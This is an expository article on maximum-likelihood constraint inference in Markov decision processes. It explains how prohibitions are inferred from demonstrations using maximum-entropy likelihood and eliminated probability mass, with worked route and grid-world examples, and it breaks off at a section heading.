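# Maximum-likelihood constraint inference in Markov decision processes

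## The problem: a known goal and unknown prohibitions

Maximum-likelihood constraint inference is a machine learning and robotics technique for inferring, from records of an agent's behaviour, what the agent is not allowed to do. The observer starts with a model of the agent's surroundings and goal. If the recorded behaviour earns less reward than the model predicts, the observer looks for prohibitions that would explain the shortfall, preferring those that make the behaviour most probable. Scobee and Sastry (2019) gave the technique its standard form in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

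*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple example. Two routes lead from a start to a goal. The shorter route passes through one spot and earns a reward of 10, while the longer one avoids the spot and earns 9. Every recorded trip takes the longer route, although nothing on the observer's map blocks the shorter one. An observer who is confident that the agent wants the reward and can find short routes will naturally guess that the spot is off limits, perhaps because of a hole in the floor, a locked door or a rule. The guess can be wrong if the observer is mistaken about what the agent wants or how well it plans.

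Prohibitions can be easier to infer from behaviour than to write down. Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remark that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task is often easy to state, such as arriving soon or using little fuel, but the prohibitions form a long list that changes with circumstances. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of human drivers, who settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars according to traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social norms. Few drivers could write out the rule they follow, but a camera over a motorway can record thousands of them following it.

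### Markov decision processes

The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Scobee and Sastry's version has six ingredients:

- a finite set of states
- for each state, the actions available in it
- for each state *s* and action *a*, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the possible next states s′
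- a probability distribution over starting states
- features, which are measurable properties of a state-action pair, such as the distance the agent covers
- a reward function R, which gives each state-action pair a number

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it may change over time. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes, up to a last time step T, the horizon. The reward of a whole trajectory ξ is the sum

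R(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), for t from 0 to T,

where the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the agent whose constraints the observer wants to infer.

For a sense of scale, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, the moves a driver can make at intersections. Their demonstrations came from the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks, with each trip as one trajectory. The reward is a negative cost that depends on time, safety, stress and fuel, and the destination is a state where no further cost accrues.

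That road model is deterministic because a given turn at a given intersection always leads to the same segment. In a stochastic MDP, an action determines only the probabilities of the next states. For example, a robot on a wet floor may choose "forward" and slide sideways. The probability of a trajectory then includes, at every step, both the policy's probability of choosing the action and the environment's probability of the outcome. This complicates inference considerably. When an agent starts from a known state in a deterministic MDP, its choices determine which states it visits, so any state it never visits is one it chose not to enter. In a stochastic MDP, the agent may have missed the state by chance, or it may stay well away because a slip could carry it in.

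### From unknown rewards to unknown prohibitions

Inferring purpose from behaviour is an old problem in control theory. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the problem of finding all the performance indices (measures of success) for which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. RAND's *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* describes a version in which the optimal policy and the constraints are given and the criterion is unknown. Constraint inference instead uses behaviour and a known criterion to infer the constraints.

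Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extended Kalman's question to MDPs. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a high reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward, given a policy or trajectories sampled from it. Ng and Russell found that the policy leaves the reward badly underdetermined, a problem they call degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, and less trivial rewards also fit the behaviour. An observer of the two routes who did not know the reward could explain the detour by a penalty of 1.5 at the spot, a penalty of 50, or some attraction along the longer road. Recording more trips of the same kind would not help to choose between these explanations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information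 about optimal behaviour. They show that, for agents whose choices are partly random, demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

Ziebart and colleagues addressed another part of the ambiguity, which is that many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrations equally well. Among the distributions that reproduce the feature totals in the data, they chose the one with maximum entropy, which makes some trajectories more likely than others only as far as those totals require. In the resulting model, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so high-reward trajectories are more likely but not certain.

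Scobee and Sastry keep this probability model but hold the reward fixed and ask which set of constraints, added to the MDP, best explains the demonstrations. Liu, Luo and colleagues explain that many combinations of a reward and a set of constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so researchers in this area generally treat the reward as observable to give the constraints a chance of being identifiable.

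An agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify what it is forbidden to do. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, three different forbidden regions fit the same path, because a path that bends around an obstacle gives little evidence about ground the agent had no reason to cross. The usual response is to look for a small set of prohibitions that explains the data, on the view that there is no evidence for a prohibition that doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

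### What the observer believes beforehand

The nominal MDP is the observer's model of the task, including the reward, before any inferred constraints are added. The method finds only differences between this model and the recorded behaviour, so the meaning of an inferred constraint depends on where the model came from. Scobee and Sastry distinguish two sources of nominal MDP.

A generic nominal MDP is deliberately broad, and its reward is usually a stock objective, such as the shortest time to the goal or the lowest energy use. One example is a model of cars in general, which has states for speeds up to 500 km/h and actions for accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road will never go above 100 km/h if its driver keeps to the speed limit, and never accelerate at more than 4 m/s² if its engine cannot manage it. Demonstrations from that car can narrow the generic model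 down to the specific one. The inference treats the legal limit and the physical limit alike, because in both cases the excluded state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, so an observer needs other information to tell them apart.

A baseline nominal MDP, by contrast, describes a single system as it was when the observer understood it well. Scobee and Sastry built theirs from people walking across an empty floor. They divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and used Ziebart's method to learn a distance-based reward from the walks. They then added an obstacle and collected demonstrations from 16 volunteers. Their constraint inference, which could forbid only floor cells, correctly located the obstacle in the middle of the floor.

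The two kinds of model lead to different errors. With a generic model, the observer chooses the reward, and anything that reward omits can be mistaken for a constraint. For example, if the reward counts only travel time, a driver who dislikes motorways will seem to be barred from them. A baseline model is less prone to this error because its reward comes from the behaviour of the same sort of agent, but it lets the observer infer only what has changed since the baseline. If people already avoided one corner of the empty room, a sufficiently flexible reward would account for the habit, and later comparisons would not reveal it.

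### Bans, penalties and cost limits

A hard constraint is a set of state-action pairs that must never occur, no matter how much reward they would bring. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) expresses this with a constraint function c that is positive exactly where the agent must not be. The condition c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 must hold with probability 1 at every time step. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a self-driving car and pedestrians, where "do not collide" is a more natural specification than a penalty for each collision.

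A penalty, unlike a ban, is a negative reward that the agent weighs against everything else, but in a single environment the two can be impossible to tell apart. Liu and colleagues use their two routes to show how they differ. Suppose the observer explains the detour by a penalty of 1.5 at the spot. The short route is then worth 8.5 and the long one 9, so the model predicts the detour, just as it would with a ban. Suppose that in a second environment the short route is still worth 10 before the penalty, but the long one is worth only 8. An agent with the learned penalty now goes through the spot, because 8.5 is more than 8, while an agent with the learned ban still goes round.

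A larger penalty would still have worked after this particular move. But if the agent always takes the better route, the detours show only that the penalty exceeds 1, and any finite penalty is worth incurring in some environment. Whether it is better to carry over a ban depends on whether the spot was a closed road or a toll gate. If it was a toll gate, an observer who inferred a ban will predict detours that nobody makes.

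Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is not. Under their conditions, one can ignore the constraints and recover a modified reward equal to the true reward minus a multiple of the safety cost, provided the class of rewards is rich enough to express that correction. But if the class is unrestricted, the recovered reward fails to generalise to nearby transition laws and arbitrary constraints. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether one could fold the constraint into the reward and skip constraint inference, which is computationally awkward. They find that this reduces complexity, but the result transfers less well to new environments.

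Constrained reinforcement learning, the branch that trains agents under constraints given in advance, mostly uses a third device, a limit on expected cost. Each state-action pair carries a cost c, and the policy must satisfy

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε.

The E stands for an average over all possible trajectories, so a single trajectory can exceed the limit. Suppose entering the spot costs 1, with no discounting and at most one entry per trip, and ε is 0.05. The agent may then enter the spot on one trip in twenty and remain within its limit. The limit becomes a hard constraint only when ε equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can incur, which in practice is usually zero. At the optimum, an agent under a cost limit behaves as though it were maximising the reward minus a penalty of λ times the cost, where the multiplier λ depends on the rewards and transitions of the environment.

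If constraints are hard, a single recorded trip through the spot proves that it isn't banned. Under a penalty or a cost limit, the same trip might only mean that crossing was worth the penalty, or that this was one of the one in twenty trips allowed to cross. Hard constraints therefore make the inference simple, because every demonstration rules out a ban on any state or action it contains. They also make it brittle, because one faulty demonstration can rule out a real ban.

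### What the inference takes for granted

Scobee and Sastry's method rests on five assumptions, and later researchers have relaxed some of them much further than others.

1. The observer knows the reward. This is the most durable of the five. Zhang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still take the reward as given in their main setting and leave the case of an unknown reward to an appendix.

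2. The observer knows the dynamics, meaning where each action leads and with what probability. Without this there is no way to compute directly how the agent would have behaved had nothing been forbidden. Malik and colleagues replace the computation with sampled trajectories, and Zhang and colleagues fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations themselves.

3. The demonstrations are independent of one another, so that the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its trajectories. Ten trips by a driver who repeats yesterday's route out of habit count as ten pieces of evidence, though they are worth little more than one. The product also applies a single reward to every trajectory. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that existing approaches typically assume one expert,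 or several with identical objectives.

4. No demonstration violates the constraint. Scobee and Sastry are explicit that all the demonstrations must respect a constraint perfectly for the method to learn it. They name this as a drawback, since people often collect trajectories without noting which of them succeeded.

5. The agent is approximately rational. It favours trajectories with a higher reward, and a rationality parameter β says how strongly. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) separates noisy or imperfect demonstrators from competent ones whose control interface limits them, so that they head for the goal by an inefficient path. Constraint inference needs demonstrators of the competent kind. A detour on its own does not reveal which kind took it, and if the observer credits a poor planner with too much skill, the planner's mistakes will look like rules.

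## Why a prohibition makes the observed behaviour more likely

If an agent always takes the best option available, every better option it passes up must contain something forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds a method on this argument. The observer knows the dynamics, the control limits, the start and goal, and a cost function, which acts as a negative reward. The method samples trajectories that obey the dynamics and control limits, share the demonstration's start and goal, and have a lower cost. The agent would have taken one of these if it were allowed, so each must break a constraint missing from the observer's model.

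Researchers still use this argument because it lets them obtain examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone having to carry it out. Zhang and colleagues use their learned dynamics to generate higher-reward trajectories close to the demonstrations, then train a neural network on these as synthetic violations.

### Many culprits and no ranking

A lower-cost trajectory may pass through many states, and the argument shows only that at least one of them is forbidden. Chou and colleagues quantify this by dividing the space into G cells, each either allowed or forbidden, which gives 2^G possible forbidden sets. A lower-cost trajectory that crosses four cells of unknown status rules out only the sets in which all four are allowed, or one in sixteen. A lower-cost trajectory that differs from a safe demonstration in a single cell proves that this cell is forbidden, which rules out half of the sets.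 Their method therefore varies short segments of a demonstration and holds the rest fixed.

Even so, some ambiguity can remain. In one test, an agent crossed a 5-by-5 grid by the shortest path that avoided a U-shaped region. There were 2^25 possible forbidden sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations cut these to 256 by showing which cells were safe, and the shorter paths the agent did not take cut them to three. These three sets differed only in two cells. Every shorter path that crossed one of these cells also crossed the other, so either or both could be forbidden.

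Chou and colleagues let the user supply a function that scores the surviving sets, such as one that favours smooth shapes. Scobee and Sastry object that this does not settle which function would rank the sets correctly. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) assigns probabilities to the constraints, but it assumes that the demonstrations are equally likely under every constraint for which they are locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve them. Under this assumption, the demonstrations rule out inconsistent constraints but do not change how the observer ranked the others beforehand.

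Suppose a driver can reach a destination by five routes. Routes 1 and 2 tie for best, routes 3 and 4 tie slightly behind them, and route 5 is the worst. Place X lies on routes 1 and 2, place Y on routes 1 and 3, and place W on routes 2 and 4. Route 5 avoids all three places. An observer has records of ten trips, all by route 5, and assumes that any ban must concern X, Y or W.

By the exclusion argument, each of the first four routes must contain a banned place. Only Y can account for route 3 and only W for route 4, so both must be banned. Those two bans also block routes 1 and 2, so we can't tell whether X is banned as well. The conclusion would be the same after one trip or ten, and also if the driver had taken route 5 once by mistake.

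### A model of imperfect choice

Real drivers don't reliably take the route that is best according to the observer's reward. Ziebart and colleagues tested their fitted model on held-out taxi trips. The model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driven distance in only 53% of the trips. An observer who used that reward and applied the exclusion argument strictly would have had to infer a closed road to explain each of the other trips.

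Chou and colleagues met the same problem with people steering a simulated car, and softened the argument by hand. They treated a trajectory that cost less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly forbidden. Between 90% and 100%, the probability fell in a straight line to zero. The maximum-entropy model replaces such hand-made scales with a rule that gives every trajectory a probability:

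P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z if ξ is feasible, and 0 otherwise.

Here R(ξ) is the reward of the whole trajectory. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all feasible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability relative to the others by e^β.

The rationality parameter β is non-negative. At zero, every feasible trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows, the agent approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward, since doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) instead interpret the randomness as the observer's uncertainty about the agent's reward, which leaves the calculation unchanged.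 Under this interpretation, a low β may describe a careful agent whose aims the observer knows only roughly.

The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, which affects how surprising it is when a path is never observed. Ziebart and colleagues compare three equally good paths between two points, where the first decision is between path 3 and a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time, based on the best reward still obtainable after each action, gives path 3 a half and the other two a quarter each. Path 3's absence from the record would seem more surprising under the second model only because of where the roads fork.

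In the five-route example, let the exponentiated rewards exp(βR) be 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2. They sum to 20, so with no bans the routes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Ten trips in a row by route 5 have a probability of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The evidence for a ban is how much more probable this record becomes when the ban is in place. The low probability is little evidence by itself, because any particular sequence of ten trips is improbable. Even ten trips by route 1 would have a probability of only about one in a million.

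The exclusion argument is the limiting case as β increases. Doubling β squares the exponentiated rewards, giving 25, 25, 16, 16 and 4, and lowers route 5's probability from 0.1 to about 0.05. As β increases without limit, that probability goes to zero unless bans block all four better routes.

### From likelihood to eliminated mass

Write C for a set of bans and D for the record of N demonstrations. The observer wants the C that is most probable given D, and Bayes' rule gives

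P(C | D) ∝ P(D | C) P(C),

where P(C) is the prior, the probability of C before any demonstration. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, under which all candidates are equally probable at the start. P(C) is then the same for every candidate, so the most probable C is the one that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The method owes the words "maximum likelihood" to this step.

A uniform prior can imply that prohibitions are common. If the candidates were all eight combinations of bans on X, Y and W, each place would have an even chance of being off limits. With the same kind of prior over the 300,000 road segments of the Pittsburgh model, the expected share of closed segments would be half.

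Because the demonstrations are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each:

P(D | C) = [1 / Z(C)^N] × ∏ exp(R(ξ)) 1_C(ξ), taken over the demonstrations ξ in D.

The indicator 1_C(ξ) is 1 if ξ obeys C and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the partition function summed only over trajectories that obey C, and R includes β.

1. If any demonstration violates C, its indicator is zero, and so is the whole product. Such a C does worse than having no bans at all, as Stocking and colleagues point out, so the observer can discard it at once.

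2. For every remaining C, all the indicators equal 1. The product of the exp(R(ξ)) terms is the same number each time, because the reward and the demonstrations are fixed. The candidates differ only in Z(C), and the most likely is the one with the smallest Z(C).

3. Let Z₀ be the partition function with no bans. Imposing C removes the forbidden trajectories from the sum, so Z(C) = Z₀ (1 − M(C)). M(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the forbidden trajectories, divided by Z₀. By the formula for P(ξ), this is the probability that an agent in the nominal MDP would take one of the trajectories that C forbids. It is the eliminated mass of C.

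The smallest Z(C) goes with the largest M(C). The observer should therefore choose the constraint with the largest eliminated mass among those that no demonstration violates. Compared with no ban, it raises the likelihood of the record by a factor of

[1 / (1 − M(C))]^N.

When a prohibition removes some trajectories, the probabilities of the rest must still add up to 1, so they all increase by the same factor. The demonstrated trajectory therefore becomes more likely, even though its reward stays the same.

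The demonstrations thus affect the ranking only by ruling candidates out. If one of the ten trips had used route 3, it would have ruled out a ban on Y, but a ban on X would still have beaten a ban on W by the same margin. When the start and goal are known beforehand, Stocking and colleagues use this to compute every eliminated mass before the first demonstration, which makes the inference itself almost instantaneous.

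The derivation is exact only for deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) derives a similar rule that replaces Z(C) with a quantity computed at the starting state. Shah and colleagues extend the trajectory likelihood to a mixture of experts who have different preferences but are subject to the same hard constraints.

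### Five routes and ten trips

None of the ten trips touches X, Y or W, so all three bans pass the first step. A ban on X removes routes 1 and 2, which have a combined weight of 5 + 5 = 10. A ban on Y removes routes 1 and 3, and a ban on W removes routes 2 and 4. Each of these pairs has a combined weight of 5 + 4 = 9.

| Ban | Routes left | Z(C) | Eliminated mass | Probability of route 5 | Likelihood of ten trips, relative to no ban |
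|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| X | 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,024 |
| Y | 2, 4, 5 | 11 | 0.45 | 2/11 (about 0.18) | about 395 |
| W | 1, 3, 5 | 11 | 0.45 | 2/11 (about 0.18) | about 395 |
| Y and W | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 billion |

The best single ban is the one on X. The exclusion argument would rule it out because it leaves routes 3 and 4 open. The maximum-entropy model allows it as an incomplete explanation, under which the driver still passed up two somewhat better routes ten times in a row. The best pair of bans, on Y and W, explains the record completely. That pair doesn't include X, which matters for a procedure that adds constraints one at a time.

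Adding a ban on X to those on Y and W leaves Z(C) at 2 and the likelihood unchanged, because the existing bans already block both routes through X. Likelihood alone therefore gives the observer no reason to leave out a superfluous ban. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the aim as the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood, where "minimal" is a separate requirement. Scobee and Sastry note that without some such restriction, the best-scoring answer would always be to forbid everything that the demonstrations don't contain.

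The last column of the table shows how evidence accumulates over repeated demonstrations. One trip by route 5 is twice as probable under a ban on X as under no ban, which is weak evidence for the ban. Ten independent trips by route 5 are 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable under the ban.

The same ten trips are strong evidence that some place is banned, but much weaker evidence of which one. They are only 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as probable under a ban on X as under a ban on Y. If there can be only one ban, the observer would need 49 such trips before a ban on X was a hundred times as likely as a ban on Y.

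### How sure to be

Ranking the candidates doesn't settle whether there is a ban at all. Stocking and colleagues estimate this for the simplest case, in which either the top-ranked constraint C is real or there is no constraint. If C is real, no demonstration can violate it. If there is no constraint, each demonstration has a probability of 1 − M(C) of avoiding the forbidden trajectories by chance. Bayes' rule then gives

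P(C | N demonstrations without a violation) = P(C) / [P(C) + (1 − M(C))^N (1 − P(C))].

The formula as they printed it has a minus sign where Bayes' rule requires the plus.

The chance that ten trips would all avoid X by coincidence is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. An observer who started with even odds on a ban would now be 99.9% sure of it. With a prior of 1 in 100, the observer would be about 91% sure, and with a prior of 1 in 10,000, only about 9%. Prohibitions are often rare among the thousands of states an agent could enter, so an observer who wants a probability as well as a ranking can't ignore the prior. Stocking and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable when several constraints may hold at once.

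### What a skipped option is worth

All of this evidence comes from the probability mass that the ban eliminates, so a skipped option counts only in proportion to how often the model predicted that the agent would take it. If the forbidden trajectories have a total probability of 0.001, ten demonstrations that avoid them raise the likelihood of the ban by just 1%. Matching the 1,024-fold increase that ten trips provide for X would take about 6,900 demonstrations.

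The prediction also depends on β. At β = 0 all five routes are equally likely, and X, Y and W each have an eliminated mass of 0.4 because each lies on two routes. Banning any one of them therefore makes the ten observed trips more likely by the same factor, about 165. At double the original β, the factor for X rises to about 6,050, which is higher than the factors for Y and W.

Scobee and Sastry's method misses a real constraint in their simulated grid world, a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left, because the ban eliminates too little probability mass. The agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the reward favours short paths. None of the 100 demonstrations contains a banned move, but the agent would hardly ever make one even if it were allowed.

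## Candidate constraints and how they are scored

To calculate eliminated masses, the observer needs a list of possible bans and has to know exactly which trajectories each one removes. Scobee and Sastry use three classes of constraint, each of them a set C of state-action pairs:

- A state constraint contains every pair whose state is sᵢ. An agent in that state has no permitted action, so in effect it may not go there.
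- An action constraint contains every pair whose action is aᵢ, whatever the state. The ban on diagonal moves that their method missed belongs to this class.
- A feature constraint contains every pair (s, a) for which φᵢ(s, a) > 0, where φᵢ is the i-th feature. If φᵢ is the length of toll road that a move covers, the constraint bans all moves along toll roads.

A minimal constraint bans one state, one action or one feature. The observer can build larger constraints by taking unions of minimal ones.

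A feature constraint bans every positive value of a feature, however small. Constraining the feature "speed" would therefore keep a car parked, not limit it to 100 km/h. The observer could add a feature that is positive only above 100 km/h, but would have to think of the right threshold beforehand. Alternatively, the observer could ban the states above 100 km/h one by one.

### Indicator features

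To put the three classes on the same footing, Scobee and Sastry introduce indicator features, which are always 0 or 1. Each original feature gets an indicator that equals 1 when the feature is positive. Each state gets one that equals 1 when the agent is in that state, and each action gets one that equals 1 when the agent takes it. With k original features, |S| states and |A| actions, there are

n = k + |S| + |A|

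indicators. If Iᵢ(s, a) is the value of the i-th indicator, every minimal constraint has the form

Cᵢ = {(s, a) : Iᵢ(s, a) = 1}.

The simulated grid world has 81 cells, eight moves and three features: distance, plus "green" and "blue", which come from acting in certain cells. Each cell, move and feature has an indicator, and each indicator gives one candidate constraint, for a total of 92. Every move covers some distance, so a constraint on distance would forbid all movement, and the first demonstration rules it out. A single calculation can score all the others, because the eliminated mass of each is the probability that a trajectory triggers its indicator at least once.

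Some ordinary rules are not on this list. For example, a sign that forbids left turns at one junction bans a single state-action pair. If one demonstration shows a driver going straight on at that junction and another shows a driver turning left elsewhere, together they rule out both a state constraint on the junction and an action constraint on left turns. The observer can find the rule only if they have already supplied a feature that marks left turns at that junction.

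### How a ban empties states

To impose C on the nominal MDP, the observer deletes the banned actions from each state and leaves the transitions and rewards as they were. The actions that remain in state s are

A_s^C = A_s \ {a : (s, a) ∈ C},

where the backslash means "without". This can leave a state with no actions at all. Scobee and Sastry call it an empty state and treat any trajectory that visits it as invalid.

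Suppose the observer bans a bridge, and the only way off its one-way approach road is over the bridge.

1. The ban deletes every action on the bridge, so the bridge is an empty state.
2. The only action on the approach road leads to the bridge. The dynamics are deterministic, so an agent that respects the ban won't take that action. The observer deletes it, and the approach road becomes empty too.
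3. The junction before the approach road loses the turn into it but still has another exit. It isn't empty, and the process stops there.

In general, the observer keeps deleting actions that lead to empty states until it reaches a fixed point, where a round deletes nothing. The process ends because there are finitely many actions and deleted actions are never restored. The empty states are then those from which the agent can't avoid breaking the ban. If the approach road were two-way, the driver could turn round and the road would stay open.

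A state where the agent is allowed to stop must have an action of its own, or this rule would treat it as a dead end. The grid world in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, for example, has a loitering action for agents that have reached the goal. When transitions are random, an action may lead to an empty state only some of the time, so the rule must be adapted.

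Banning a state also rules out every state that inevitably leads to it, so different bans can have identical effects. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an agent has the same optimal policies whether it must avoid a set of failure states or all the states from which failure is inevitable. Control theorists call the larger set the backward reachable tube. In the example, banning the bridge removes the same through trips as banning both the bridge and its approach road, so the two bans have equal likelihood. If no other road leads to the bridge, banning only the approach road also gives the same likelihood.

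The difference matters when someone applies the inferred constraint to another vehicle. Qadri and colleagues trained a neural network to infer constraints from about 200 demonstrations by a simulated car-like robot that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They did this for an agile robot and for one with less control over its speed and turning. The inferred region was larger for the less agile robot, which has to start avoiding the obstacle sooner. Applying that region to the agile robot would keep it needlessly far from the obstacle.

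### The forbid-everything solution

The grid world has up to 648 state-action pairs, so there are up to about 10^195 possible sets of banned pairs. If the observer may choose any of these sets, no search is necessary. Banning a pair never lowers the likelihood unless a demonstration contains that pair, so banning every pair absent from the demonstrations maximizes the likelihood, although banning fewer pairs may give the same likelihood.

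Suppose each of the five routes includes its own stretch of road, and the observer can infer a ban on any of these stretches. A driver under no constraint makes one trip, by route 1, which ties for the best. Inferring bans on the other four stretches raises the probability of that trip from 0.25 to 1, so the observer wrongly concludes from a single trip that the driver had no choice. If the driver takes route 2 the next day, the observer has to drop one ban but will keep the other three.

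Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that such a constraint forbids everything the demonstrators did not do, safe or unsafe, and is likely to generalise poorly to a new reward. For instance, a kitchen robot that learned from people making toast might avoid the sink when its next job was washing up. They cite Scobee and Sastry's method as prone to this problem, although Scobee and Sastry restrict the candidate set to avoid it.

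Forbidding everything the demonstrations never visit would be reasonable if they covered all the safe ground. Qadri and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator has some probability of visiting every state from which it can still stay safe, the states it never visits are exactly those where failure is inevitable. But even with about 200 start and goal combinations, their network made errors that they attribute to thin coverage of some areas.

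As Kim and colleagues describe it, Lindner and colleagues' method is designed to treat all unseen behaviour as unsafe and let the learner use only mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories. It works without a known reward, but the learner may perform very badly on a new task.

### Restricting the choice

One remedy is a library of plausible constraints. Scobee and Sastry cite McPherson and colleagues, who used reachability theory to calculate a family of likely unsafe sets. A library can include complicated shapes that would take many minimal constraints to build. But if the real constraint isn't in the library, the observer will choose whichever listed constraint removes the most probability without contradicting the demonstrations.

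Another remedy is to charge for each constraint. In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues write the objective as

maximise log M(C) − α|C|,

subject to no demonstration violating C. M(C) is the eliminated mass, |C| is the size of the constraint set, and α sets the price of size. The unit of size makes a difference. If |C| counts state-action pairs, a ban on one move in the grid world can cost 81 units and a ban on one cell only eight. Scobee and Sastry suggest counting minimal constraints, so that each of these bans costs one.

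With that count, the ten trips by route 5 give a ban on X a score of −0.69 − α and the pair of bans on Y and W a score of −0.11 − 2α. The pair scores higher if α is below about 0.59, and the ban on X scores higher if α is above that. Adding a ban on X to the pair lowers the score by another α without raising the likelihood, so the penalty excludes this superfluous ban, which likelihood alone could not do.

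Oddly, the objective as written doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so one trip by route 5 supports the pair over X as strongly as ten do. Maximizing it also never gives the answer that there is no constraint, because an empty set eliminates no probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any permitted ban that eliminates some probability therefore scores higher than the empty set, however large α is.

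Penalising the log-likelihood itself avoids both problems. Relative to no ban, the score becomes

N log[1 / (1 − M(C))] − α|C|.

For the ten trips, the pair now scores 23.0 − 2α, X scores 6.9 − α, and banning nothing scores zero. The pair scores highest until α reaches about 11.5, above which the observer infers no constraint. After a single trip, that threshold is about 1.15. The penalty is equivalent to replacing the uniform prior with one under which each additional ban makes a set e^α times less probable.

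With either penalty, the search is still very large. The grid world's 92 minimal constraints have about 5 × 10^27 combinations, and each additional state, action or feature doubles that number. When there are too many candidates to list, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a neural network to rate each state-action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The training objective penalizes the network for rating trajectories below 1, which encourages it to explain the demonstrations with as few prohibitions as possible. The 2024 survey prints this term with a plus sign, which would encourage more prohibitions.

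Scobee and Sastry reduce the computation by limiting the candidate set to minimal constraints, which the observer adds one at a time until a stopping rule ends the process. In the grid world, each round compares at most 92 candidates. The observer can still build a large constraint this way, but only if each part improves the fit enough to pass the stopping rule.

Kim and colleagues collect demonstrations of several tasks that have different known rewards but the same dynamics and constraint. The additional tasks can rule out false constraints that repeated demonstrations of one task would not. For example, people washing dishes show that the sink is permitted, even if nobody making toast goes near it.

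Even with more tasks, the candidates still need to be restricted. Kim and colleagues analyse the general case, in which the constraint assigns a numerical cost to every state-action pair. Their condition for identifying these costs up to a common scale requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs, which would be 648 for the grid world. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must be what stops each one from earning more reward. They call this condition strong, and in their experiments they recovered the true constraint on certain tasks by limiting the kinds of constraint function they considered.

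### The advantage of size

If one candidate contains another, it forbids every trajectory that the other forbids, so its eliminated mass is at least as large. Stocking and colleagues, whose candidates are regions of a continuous state space, therefore advise making the regions equal in size. A larger region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's suboptimal behaviour, so its score isn't directly comparable with a smaller one's.

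Suppose the five-route map also has a district that includes both X and Y. A ban on the district removes routes 1, 2 and 3, which together have 14 of the total weight of 20, so its eliminated mass is 0.7. It therefore scores higher than a ban on X (0.5) or on Y (0.45). Under a uniform prior, the observer considers the closure of a whole district as likely beforehand as the closure of a single place.

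A larger ban is also easier to refute, since a demonstration that enters any part of it rules it out. Without a ban, the probability that ten independent trips all avoid the district is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for X. Size is therefore most misleading when there are few demonstrations.

Using minimal constraints reduces the differences in size between candidates but doesn't remove them, because "minimal" refers to the number of indicators. In the grid world, a state constraint covers at most eight state-action pairs, while an action constraint can cover 81. Scores put the classes of constraint on a common probability scale, but the observer still has to supply the assumption that all the candidates are equally plausible.

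### Scoring every candidate in one pass

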